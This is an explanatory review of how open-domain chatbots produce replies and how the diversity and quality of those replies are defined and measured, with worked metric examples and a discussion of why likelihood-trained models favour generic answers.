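# Diversity and Quality in Open-Domain Chatbot Replies

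## How a chatbot arrives at a reply, and what diversity and quality mean

An open-domain chatbot is a computer program that converses with people on any topic, without a set task to complete. It replies to a context, which is a message or the conversation so far. Such programs have had two persistent faults. Some replies make no sense in the conversation, while generic replies, such as "I don't know", make sense but would fit almost any context. Developers can make replies less generic by making them more varied, but Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) note in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* that this typically makes them somewhat less coherent with the context. How far that trade-off holds depends on how variety and quality are defined, and on where each enters the process of producing a reply.

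### Open-domain conversation and its many good replies

*Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides dialogue systems into task-oriented and open-domain ones. A task-oriented system books a cinema ticket or reserves a restaurant table, and its designers can check whether the booking went through. An open-domain system just chats. A single conversation can include both kinds of exchange. In a sample dialogue from *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), a manager exchanges greetings with an assistant, asks where sales are lagging and then has the assistant set up a meeting. The manager can check whether the sales figures are right and whether the meeting is in the calendar, but there is no similar test for the greeting.

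"Domain" is also ambiguous. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) point out in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* that it could mean the topic or the kind of activity. For example, two people talking about a trip to Paris could be reminiscing, asking for advice, or planning it. They had earlier sorted a set of published chats with Meena by activity. Meena is a Google chatbot that Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Almost all of the chats were small talk, as were the comparison chats between Google employees whom the Meena team had paired at random and asked to talk about anything. People who share no situation or purpose apparently fall back on small talk. An evaluation based on such chats therefore covers a narrower range of conversation than "open" suggests.

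Even within small talk, one context has many good replies. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to an emergency operator. The operator might ask when it happened, whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or might promise to send someone. These replies share little wording or meaning, but all of them are fine. Researchers call this the one-to-many property of dialogue.

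Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, attribute the diversity of good replies to things that the text of a conversation leaves out, such as the hobbies of the person answering. For their tests on recorded telephone conversations, they gathered an average of 6.69 extra reference replies per context. The references for each context contained an average of 4.2 different dialogue acts, which are kinds of conversational move such as asking a question or giving an opinion. Good replies to one context can thus differ in purpose as well as wording.

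People have little trouble writing such alternatives when asked. Gupta and colleagues paid crowd workers to write four more replies to each of 6,740 contexts, then gave a sample to raters, who found 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the original ones.

Task-oriented dialogue can also have several appropriate replies in the same context, but *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context* (2019) describes this as more noticeable in social chat, where "I don't know" can be a valid answer to every question without engaging anyone.

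### Generating a reply and retrieving one

A generative chatbot writes its reply word by word using a language model, which predicts the next word from the words before it. The model gives each possible next word a probability, usually written p(word | context), where the bar means "given". In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the word after it. Once it has picked "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77.

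Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a longer stretch. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Carrying the multiplication through to the last word gives the probability of a whole reply:

p(reply | context) = p(word 1 | context) × p(word 2 | context, word 1) × … × p(last word | context, all earlier words)

This number is the likelihood of the reply. It is a conditional probability because it depends on the context. "Me too!" may be quite likely after a remark about loving tennis and very unlikely after a question about the time. The likelihood is an estimate, learned from large amounts of text, of what people tend to write, and it does not directly measure whether the reply is good. Long replies have low likelihoods because every extra word multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so developers often correct for length when comparing replies.

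A decoding procedure uses the model's probabilities to choose the words of the reply. It might always take the most likely word, or it might draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

A retrieval chatbot picks its reply from a collection of replies that people have given in past conversations. Gupta and colleagues describe a common design, the dual encoder. One part of the system turns the context into a list of numbers, another does the same for a stored reply, and the system combines the two lists into a single score of how well they match. In training, the system learns to score the real reply to a context above replies picked at random. To answer a new context, it scores every reply in its training data and returns the one with the highest score.

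According to Ni and colleagues, retrieved replies read well because people wrote them, but the collection is finite, and even the best match may be only loosely related to the context. Generated replies can address any context directly, but they are sometimes incoherent and tend to be dull. Some systems combine the approaches, either by choosing between retrieved and generated replies or by using a generative model to rewrite a retrieved reply.

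Both approaches can build a candidate pool, a set of possible replies, and then apply a rule to choose one. Meena generates 20 replies by random sampling and outputs the one with the highest probability. The basic version of its successor, LaMDA, samples 16 and scores them by likelihood and length (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). In the further-trained version, a component trained on human ratings ranks the replies. A dual encoder uses its entire collection as the pool. Lee and colleagues prompt a language model for five deliberately different replies and score them with a model trained on people's preferences.

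Separating the pool of candidate replies from the choice among them is useful because variety can be lost at either step. If all the candidates are versions of one sentence, no selection rule can add variety. Even when the candidates are varied, the person chatting never sees that variety if the rule always picks the safest one.

### Three senses of diversity

Researchers use "diversity" for three different properties of a chatbot:

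- Test-set diversity is how much its replies differ across different contexts.
- Candidate diversity is how much several replies to the same context differ from one another.
- Turn-to-turn diversity is how much its successive replies within one conversation differ.

A chatbot can have any of these without the others. A dual encoder that always returns its best match will give a hundred different answers to a hundred different questions if its collection is rich enough, but it will give the same answer every time it is asked the same question. It has test-set diversity but no variety for a given context. A program that ignores the context and picks at random from twenty stock remarks will give up to twenty different answers to a repeated question, and two successive remarks will usually differ. Over a thousand contexts, however, it still produces only twenty sentences. The most common measure,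 distinct-n, counts different word sequences across all contexts. Gupta and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether a model can give several valid replies to the same context.

Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena, "Why do you like the ocean?" and collected ten replies by beam search, a decoding procedure that looks for the most probable reply. This pool had almost no candidate diversity. Seven replies were variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it", and three were variants of "Why don't you like the ocean?" Ten replies randomly sampled from the same network included one about snorkelling and studying marine biology in Hawaii, one about the smell of the sea in California and one written as if by a native of the desert. Since the network was the same, the difference in variety came from decoding alone.

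Recent large language models show a similar split between the senses of diversity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and scored the replies' similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity among one model's replies to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs from the whole collection, which mostly answered different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. By this measure, the models' replies vary a great deal across contexts and very little within one.

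The contrast is probably too sharp. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, since any two answers to one request will share its subject. They attribute much of the measured sameness to this, although some of it remained after their analysis, and they leave open whether the effect Jiang and colleagues describe is real. Candidate diversity and test-set diversity should therefore be judged by different standards, and a similarity of 0.8 between two answers to the same question is not by itself a sign of failure.

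Replies can also vary in wording or in meaning. Lee and colleagues give two sentences about heavy rain that share almost no words but state the same fact. When they ran the same request five times through Llama2-7b, a small language model, human judges found on average only 2.33 different meanings among the five replies. When they instead asked for the replies one at a time, each different from those before it, the average rose to 4.58. The number of coherent replies did not fall (4.73 before, 4.85 after), so in this case the extra variety came without the usual loss of quality.

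Successive turns in a conversation can repeat the same tactic even when their wording and meaning differ. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, labelled the tactics in emotional-support conversations, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating a feeling. Human supporters reused a tactic in their next turn 27% of the time, compared with 50% to 56% for three language models. But the people and the models scored practically the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning between successive turns.

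### The parts of quality

Quality, like diversity, has several parts. Raters commonly judge some or all of four: fluency, relevance to the context, specificity and interestingness. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), users marked replies that did not sound human (fluency), did not make sense (relevance, which most researchers call sensibleness) or "could have been used in many different situations" (specificity). No model was best on all four parts. Users rated TextDavinci best on fluency, sensibleness and interestingness, but they were about as willing to keep talking to an older model, Davinci, whose replies were the most specific.

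The same label can mean different things in different studies. Adiwardana and colleagues required a sensible reply to be completely reasonable in its context, which ruled out contradictions and factual errors. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), raters judged whether they could understand the reply's meaning, which is closer to fluency. Three of the systems in that study scored about 0.85 on sensibleness but between 0.70 and 0.74 on interestingness.

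A reply can be fluent and relevant but still dull. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. The team therefore also asked raters whether each sensible reply was specific to its context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" fails because it would fit dozens of other conversations, while a remark about Roger Federer passes. GenericBot scored 0% on specificity and DialoGPT scored 39%.

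In free conversation, 97% of human turns were sensible and 75% were specific. Because a reply had to be sensible to count as specific, about 22% of human turns made sense but were not tied to their context. Some generic replies are therefore normal, and a chatbot that never gave one would be unlike the people it learned from. Specificity is also harder to judge than sensibleness, since raters agreed with one another 66% of the time on specificity and 76% on sensibleness.

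Specific replies can also be dull. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of answering a question about how to throw a ball by saying that you pick it up and then throw it. This reply is fluent, relevant and specific, but useless. A better one would describe how to hold the ball, swing the arm and let go. To capture the difference, they added a score for interestingness, asking raters whether a reply would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or was unexpected, witty or insightful. They kept the questions in sequence, so a reply that was not sensible automatically failed on specificity and interestingness, and one that was not specific failed on interestingness. A chatbot that gains variety by writing odd sentences can therefore lose on all three scores, even if those sentences are specific and amusing.

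Scores of this kind already partly measure diversity. A specific reply is by definition one that would not suit many other contexts, so a chatbot with high specificity cannot keep repeating the same few sentences and must have fairly high test-set diversity. Adiwardana and colleagues average sensibleness and specificity, which gives GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%, although GenericBot scores higher on sensibleness alone. If an experiment finds that such a score rises with test-set diversity, part of the correlation may come from how the two are defined.

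Diversity in the other two senses does not raise a chatbot's specificity score in the same way. A chatbot with only one apt reply to each context could get full marks. Raters can also miss repetition between turns if they score each reply on its own. Zhan and colleagues measured empathy and the repetition of tactics separately because a model can score well on empathy by repeating one effective pattern in every turn, and can avoid repetition by giving incoherent support.

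## How diversity is measured

Every common measure of diversity gives a set of replies a single score. Some measures compare words, while others compare phrases or meanings, and researchers differ in which replies they include in the set. Scoring one reply to each of several thousand contexts measures test-set diversity, while scoring ten replies to the same context measures candidate diversity. The same formula works on either set, so two studies can use the same name for scores that measure different properties.

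To illustrate the calculations, suppose a chatbot answers "I do not know" twice and "I am at work" once.

### Distinct-n

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced distinct-n in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. The score is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies, divided by a total. Suppose the replies are "I do not know", "I do not know" and "I am at work". They contain 12 words, of which 7 are different, so distinct-1 is 7/12, or 0.58. For distinct-2, the sequences are pairs of neighbouring words. The replies contain 9 pairs, of which 6 are different.

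Papers divide those 6 pairs by different totals. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) divides by the number of pairs, which gives 6/9, or 0.67. Li and colleagues divide by the number of words, which gives 6/12, or 0.50. The choice matters most for short replies. A two-word reply contains only one pair, so a chatbot that always answered in two words could never score above 0.50 when dividing by words, however varied its replies were.

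The choice of which replies to score together makes a much bigger difference. Li and colleagues pooled the replies to 2,114 Twitter messages and computed one score for the pool. The systems they compared scored between 0.02 and 0.10 on distinct-1 and between 0.11 and 0.36 on distinct-2. In *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019) instead computed one score for each prompt's ten replies and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. Their distinct-2 scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.87.

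The second set of numbers is higher mainly because the sets are smaller. Words such as "I" and "the" add to the count of different words only once, but they add to the total every time they occur, which is a few times in ten short replies and hundreds of times in two thousand. In the example, if the chatbot met the same three contexts again and gave the same three replies, the set would have 24 words but still only 7 different ones. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.58 to 0.29, although the chatbot had not changed. Pooled scores are therefore comparable only when their test sets are about the same size.

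A chatbot can also score high on one kind of measure and low on the other. For example, a chatbot might give the same ten replies to every context, each with five different words that appear in none of the others. It would score 50/50, or 1, on any one context, but 50/5,000, or 0.01, when its replies to 100 contexts are pooled.

### The effect of length

Longer replies lower distinct-n for the same reason that larger test sets do. Psychologists met this problem decades earlier, when they used the ratio of different words to total words to assess the language of children with communication disorders. The more a child said, the lower the ratio fell, because every further word raised the total but only some were new. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) cites this work and shows the same effect in sets of 2,000 sentences, where distinct-1 dropped sharply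 as the sentences got longer. This happened with real film subtitles and with artificial text whose word probabilities stayed fixed, so a change in vocabulary could not have caused the drop. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's score just by changing a decoding setting to shorten its replies.

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD). Instead of dividing by the number of words, they divide by the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length:

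EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

Here N is the number of different words in the replies, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The formula is based on drawing C words at random from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely. The chance that one draw misses a given word is (V − 1)/V, and the chance that all C draws miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the word appears at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected number of different words.

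Liu and colleagues recommend a common vocabulary size such as 30,522, the size used by Google's language model BERT. For the 12-word example, the expected number of distinct words is almost exactly 12, so the score stays at 0.58. The correction starts to matter in longer texts. Doubling a text from 20,000 to 40,000 words raises the expected number from about 14,700 to about 22,300, so the divisor grows by about half, whereas the divisor of distinct-1 would double.

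In a test of EAD, the corrected version of distinct-1, crowd workers rated the diversity of replies from ten dialogue methods. On a dataset of everyday conversations, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On film subtitles, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.65. In one case, two methods tied on distinct-1, but the one with longer replies scored higher on both EAD and the human ratings.

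These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The sample was only ten methods, and the instructions told raters that new words are harder to add in a longer sentence and asked them to allow for it. In effect, the raters applied the correction that their ratings were then used to support. Liu and colleagues also found that EAD still falls with length on Twitter data, possibly because the platform's length limit makes people pack more into fewer words. They advise checking how EAD behaves on the training data before using it.

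The bias towards short text matters even more when developers use a diversity measure to choose training examples. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) used pairs of short stories to teach a language model a preference. When they selected pairs for diversity without controlling for length, the preferred stories were on average about 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. Their method accepts a pair only if the stories' lengths differ by no more than five words, and they evaluate the results with Diversity Decile, a measure that adjusts for length.

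### N-gram entropy and Self-BLEU

Distinct-n also ignores how often each word occurs. A set in which one word dominates can score the same as a set with an even spread. N-gram entropy (Ent-n) takes frequency into account. If p(w) is the share of all n-word sequences in the set that are the sequence w, then

Ent-n = − Σ p(w) × log p(w)

with the sum running over the different sequences. In the example, "I" makes up 3 of the 12 words, "do", "not" and "know" 2 each, and the other three words 1 each. With natural logarithms, Ent-1 is 1.86. Another 12-word set might also have 7 different words but use one of them six times and the rest once each. Its distinct-1 would still be 0.58, but its Ent-1 would be only 1.59.

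Ent-n has no fixed upper limit because its maximum is the logarithm of the number of different sequences, which grows with the set. Ippolito and colleagues report Ent-2 scores between about 3 and 4.4 with ten replies per prompt. In *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, Han, Kim and Chang (2022) pooled replies to thousands of contexts and report scores between about 8 and 12.6. As with distinct-n, only scores from similar sets are comparable.

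Self-BLEU measures how much a chatbot's replies overlap, so a lower score means more diversity. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation metric that checks how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation. Self-BLEU instead compares each reply with the chatbot's other replies. Some papers report it on a scale from 0 to 1 and others, such as *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), from 0 to 100.

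If each reply in the example is compared with both others at once, the two copies of "I do not know" score 1 because they match exactly. "I am at work" shares only the word "I" with the others and no word pair, so it scores 0, and the average is 0.67. If the replies are instead compared two at a time, only one of the three pairs matches, and the average is 0.33. A Self-BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the replies were compared. The measure is also slow on large sets because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of replies. For example, two thousand replies form almost two million pairs.

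All these measures compare only the words used. Li and colleagues found that penalising overlap between replies increased variety in wording but not in meaning. Their example is "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", which share only one word. A chatbot that alternates between them scores as quite diverse on Distinct-n, Ent-n and Self-BLEU.

### Measures of meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use a language model that turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the average similarity over all pairs of replies. Tevet and Berant put a minus sign in front so that a higher number means more diversity:

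diversity = − (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Suppose that the model gives the two copies of "I do not know" a similarity of 1, and each copy a similarity of 0.2 to "I am at work". The average similarity is 0.47, so the diversity is −0.47. The formula works with any measure of similarity between two sentences, including one that counts shared words.

Two sets of replies can have the same average pairwise similarity but different numbers of distinct replies. If ten replies form two groups of five copies, and the groups have nothing in common, 20 of the 45 pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.44. Ten different replies that all moderately resemble one another could have the same average.

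The semantic entropy measure of Han and colleagues, Sem-Ent, looks at groups directly. They start with the human replies in a training set, turn them into embeddings with DialoGPT and use a standard clustering method to sort them into 20 groups. They then place each of the chatbot's replies in the nearest group and calculate the share p(j) of replies in each group j:

Sem-Ent = − Σ p(j) × log p(j)

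Sem-Ent is 0 if all replies fall in one group and log 20, about 3.0, if they spread evenly over all 20. If two copies of "I do not know" fell in one group and one reply of "I am at work" in another, the groups' shares would be 2/3 and 1/3 and the score would be 0.64. Han and colleagues use one reply for each context in a test set, so Sem-Ent measures diversity across the test set.

One study compared automatic measures of diversity with human judgement, using eight chatbots made by combining two language models with four decoding procedures. For every pair of chatbots, crowd workers read both sets of replies to ten contexts and judged which set was more diverse. The chatbots' human scores correlated with Sem-Ent at 0.81, Ent-3 at 0.70, distinct-3 at 0.35 and distinct-1 at −0.04.

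Distinct-n looks like a poor guide here, but Sem-Ent's lead over n-gram entropy is less certain because the correlations are based on only eight chatbots. The correlation for Ent-3 is also far above those for Ent-2 (0.45) and Ent-4 (0.39). There is no obvious reason why three-word sequences should match human judgement so much better than sequences of two or four, and jumps like this are common in small samples. On a second question, about which set was more interesting, Ent-3 had a slightly higher rank correlation than Sem-Ent (0.71 against 0.67).

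An even spread is also a questionable ideal. Almost half of the human replies in the training set fell in five of the 20 groups, which held many generic replies such as "Thank you." A chatbot with the maximum score would therefore spread its replies more evenly than people do.

Another approach is to check how many kinds of human reply a chatbot can produce. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) built a test set for this in *LSDSCC*, using 300 messages from a film forum on Reddit. For each message they collected up to 15 suitable human replies and had annotators group them by meaning. One message had eight human replies in four groups. The chatbot's replies matched three of the groups, which gives a Mean Diversity Score of 3/4. Those three groups contained seven of the eight human replies, which gives a Probabilistic Diversity Score of 7/8.

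These scores had rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.39 with human ratings of diversity. One likely reason is that the method uses word overlap to assign every reply to its closest group, even if none is close. A poor reply can therefore get credit for a group it hardly belongs to.

### Whether people can judge diversity

These comparisons assume that human ratings are a sound standard. Tevet and Berant tested this with sets of replies whose diversity they already knew. A crowd worker wrote five replies to a context, making them as different as possible in content and structure. The same worker then rephrased one of them five times, keeping its content. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a uniform set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Both sets vary in wording, so the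 only difference between them should be how much their content varies.

Ten other workers then rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. Tevet and Berant looked for the cutoff that best separated varied sets from uniform ones and calculated the share of sets it classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%. They did the same for the automatic measures.

| Kind of text | Human ratings | Sentence embeddings | Distinct-n |
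|---|---|---|---|
| Endings to a short story | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Continuations of three words | 89% | 81% | 68% |

People can judge diversity of content, which distinct-n mostly does not measure. Tevet and Berant conclude that people are substantially better than any automatic measure. That holds for stories and continuations, but on replies, the case closest to a chatbot, people beat embeddings by only two percentage points over 200 sets. The gap was wider on a harder selection of replies, chosen so that distinct-n carried no information, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for people and 0.60 for the best automatic measure.

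Quality can also bias raters' judgments of diversity. In pilot experiments with graduate students in language processing, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but poor in quality. To reduce this bias, they changed the questionnaire so that workers first wrote a reply of their own, which made sure they had read the context. Workers then rated the quality of one reply in the set, and finally the diversity of the whole set, with an explicit instruction to ignore quality. The idea is that people who have already rated quality are less likely to let it affect their diversity rating.

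The pilot also showed that people struggle with sets of more than ten replies. In a later comparison, rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of every pair and adding up the results. The pairwise method also cost about three times as much.

The bias affects the interpretation of other studies. Some decoding procedures produce odd replies with unusual words, which raise distinct-n. If raters score these replies lower for being odd, distinct-n will appear to disagree with human judgement even where it has correctly measured more variety. This could partly explain distinct-n's weak result in the study by Han and colleagues.

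### Measures proposed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on large language models mostly looks at several replies to one request, and much of it uses another model as the judge. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, uses a score called Distinct, which has little in common with distinct-n despite the name. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a trained classifier compares each reply with all earlier ones and decides whether it is functionally equivalent to any of them. A reply that matches an earlier one joins its group, and any other reply starts a new group. The score depends on the number of groups, which would be two for the example.

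The result depends on the classifier's accuracy. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) point out in *I've Seen How This Goes* that the classifier is 79% accurate, so a new measure that agrees with its labels may just share its errors. NoveltyBench also combines the grouping with a quality score, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) argues that the combined score penalises replies that a model generates later. The paper proposes "diversity coverage", which measures how much of the range of valid answers a set of replies covers, whatever their order.

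Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure based on the idea that if replies are diverse, reading some of them should not help anyone predict the next. It needs no embeddings or classifier. They feed the replies to a language model one after another and measure how surprising the last one is, in bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter). They multiply this by a coherence term, which is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise per byte when the model is given each reply on its own.

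Suppose each reply alone takes the model 1 bit per byte to encode, which makes the coherence 0.5. If the last reply still takes 0.8 bits per byte after the model has read the others, the score is 0.40. If the replies are near copies, the last might take 0.1 bits per byte, and the score would be 0.05. Random letters might take 7 bits per byte however many the model has read. They would look extremely diverse without the coherence term, but their coherence is 1/128, which lowers the score to about 0.05.

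The measure works less well than the simpler comparison of embeddings. On the human-written sets from Tevet and Berant's project, it did best on three-word continuations, where it classified 85% correctly, compared with 90% for embeddings. In a test with artificial sets, one of the two scoring models also gave varied but scrambled text a higher score (0.29) than varied and coherent text (0.19). The ten coherent replies were of only three kinds, so the last one was fairly predictable from the others.

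A simpler option is to ask a large language model which of two sets of replies is more diverse. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that such a judge agreed with people on most of 18 prompts. But the judge and the people were comparing a model trained for diversity with its baseline, so the difference may have been easy to see.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares word-overlap measures, embeddings and a model judge on 5,809 sets of ten replies from five generation methods. The three largely agreed on which methods gave the most diverse and novel replies. They agreed much less on which of the ten replies to one prompt was the most novel, with word overlap and the model judge differing most. Any of the three may be good enough to rank systems, but a score for a single set of replies depends a good deal on the measure.

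### What a high score cannot show

None of the measures of words or phrases checks whether the replies make sense. Suppose that a second chatbot picks words at random and answers "lamp under seventeen quickly", "of marble the sings" and "yellow because four river". It beats the first chatbot on every count:

| Measure | "I do not know" (twice), "I am at work" | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
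| Distinct-2, over word pairs | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Ent-1 | 1.86 | 2.48 |
| Self-BLEU, against all other replies (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Measures of meaning have a similar weakness, because most of them ignore the context. Shuffling a chatbot's replies to a thousand messages, so that nearly every reply was paired with the wrong message, would not change the pooled distinct-n, Ent-n, Self-BLEU or Sem-Ent. A program that picked at random from 20 stock sentences, one from each of Han and colleagues' groups, would get close to the maximum Sem-Ent. These scores also ignore the order of replies, so repetition within a conversation needs separate measures, such as how often a chatbot reuses a tactic in its next turn.

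Han and colleagues therefore advise always reporting Sem-Ent together with a measure of coherence. Other researchers include quality in the score. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) train a model with a reward for stories that differ in genre, style, tone and named characters or places. A story receives the diversity part of the reward only if its quality score reaches a minimum. They exclude word-based and embedding-based measures from the reward because the model could learn to exploit them during training. But a combined score is harder to interpret than two separate ones, since it can rise through more variety, better replies or a large gain in one that outweighs a loss in the other.

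## Why models trained on likelihood give generic replies

Developers train a generative chatbot on pairs of contexts and replies from human conversations, adjusting the model to raise the likelihood of each human reply given its context. When a user writes something new, the decoding procedure, often beam search, looks for the most likely reply. Together, these steps favour replies that people give after many different contexts.

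### From human replies to stock phrases

Suppose that "What are you doing?" occurs 100 times in the training data. Ten of the replies are "Nothing", and the other 90 are all different, such as "I'm painting the fence". The likelihood of these replies is highest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so a well-trained model gives "Nothing" a probability of 0.10 and each of the other replies 0.01. The model accurately puts 90% of the probability on specific replies, but "Nothing" is still the most likely single reply, so a chatbot that picks the most likely reply will give it every time.

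Few real messages are repeated often. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csaky, Purgai and Recski, 2019) reports that 60,000 of the 72,000 different messages in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, had only one reply. A model therefore has to generalise from similar messages. The same specific answer seldom follows two similar messages, but "I don't know" follows many different questions, and each occurrence makes the model more likely to give that reply to questions in general.

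*Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes* (2019) describes these patterns as two imbalances in dialogue data. In a one-to-many imbalance, a generic reply appears more often than any one of the more interesting replies to the same context. In a many-to-one imbalance, very similar replies follow many different contexts, so the model can give the same reply to many of them, which lowers test-set diversity.

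A chatbot's bias toward generic wording can begin with the first word of a reply. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, found that 74% of a chatbot's replies to contexts held out of training began with "I", compared with 14% of the human replies in its training data. They attribute this to training, because a frequent word adds more to the total error than a rare one and so has more influence on the model. But decoding alone could produce much of the gap. Their basic chatbot always picks the most likely next word, so it begins with "I" whenever that is the most likely first word, even if its probability is only 0.2.

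Li and colleagues, who introduced distinct-n, had already described the problem in film subtitles. The words "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of their training sentences. After training, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's output. The first figure covers a single phrase and the second covers four whole replies, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

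For "How old are you?", the model's top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per word. "I'm fine" scored −1.06 and "Twenty-five" −1.64. These scores correspond to per-word probabilities of about 0.45 for "I don't know" and 0.19 for "Twenty-five".

Splitting the probability among many ages can explain why no single age ranked first, but it hardly explains why "I'm fine" ranked above them all. The correction for length may account for part of this, because averaging over words favors a phrase whose later words are easy to predict once it has begun. The rest of the effect suggests that the model's probabilities depended too little on the question, which is a different problem from choosing the most likely reply when the probabilities are accurate.

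### The argument about universal replies

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, tried to derive the problem mathematically. They call replies such as "That's great!" universal, and they split the likelihood of a reply into two factors:

p(reply | context) = p(words | context) × p(reply | words, context)

The first factor is the probability of selecting the reply's words, and the second is the probability of putting them in the order in which they appear.

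Word selection is hard when a context has many good replies. If people have given K different replies equally often, none of them can have a probability above 1/K, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Wu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to add the film *Metropolis* to a list. One reply praises the film, others praise its background art or its director, and another asks whether it is based on a book. The words these replies share are mostly common ones such as "I", "is" and "film", so the model learns to give those words the highest probabilities. In translation, two French versions of the same message use nearly the same words, so K is close to 1 and this limit hardly matters.

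Wu and colleagues argue that context has almost no effect on word order. Once the words are chosen, a reply's probability depends mainly on how common that sentence is in general, and universal replies are by definition common. The model therefore learns to write grammatical sentences from its chosen words but learns little about whether a sentence answers the message.

The ceiling of 1/K requires few assumptions, but it applies less widely than the argument implies. Wu and colleagues trained on almost six million pairs from a Chinese social media site, where 70% of messages had exactly one reply, 24% had two and 6% had more. If K counts only replies to the exact same message, it is 1 for most messages, as in translation. The argument still works if K also counts replies to similar messages, since a neural network generalises across them, but Wu and colleagues did not measure that number.

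The claim about word order is weaker. The proof counts a reply as universal if all its words come from a list of more than a thousand very common ones. "My brother is at school" would count, although it answers few questions. The proof then assumes that every universal reply follows a large number of messages, which is true of "I don't know" but not of most sentences made of common words. It also treats the words as independent of one another, whereas a chatbot picks each word based on those before it.

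### A test with shuffled translations

The kind of neural network used for dialogue usually translates without falling back on stock sentences. In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) suspected that the difference lies in the data, because a sentence has only a few correct translations but a message can have many good replies. To test this, they trained an English-to-German translation model on data in which some of the English sentences were paired with randomly chosen German ones. They compared its output with that of a dialogue model that had the same network and settings but was trained on film conversations.

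| Model | Output length, as a share of human text | Entropy of the words in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 81.3% | 7.92 (human replies: 8.91) |
| Translation, no shuffling | 98.9% | 9.98 (human translations: 10.2) |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9% | 9.81 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6% | 9.66 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6% | 9.39 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0% | 4.46 |

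As shuffling increased, the translations became shorter and their entropy fell, meaning that a few words made up more of the output, as in dialogue. This supports the idea that a loose link between input and output leads to short, common sentences.

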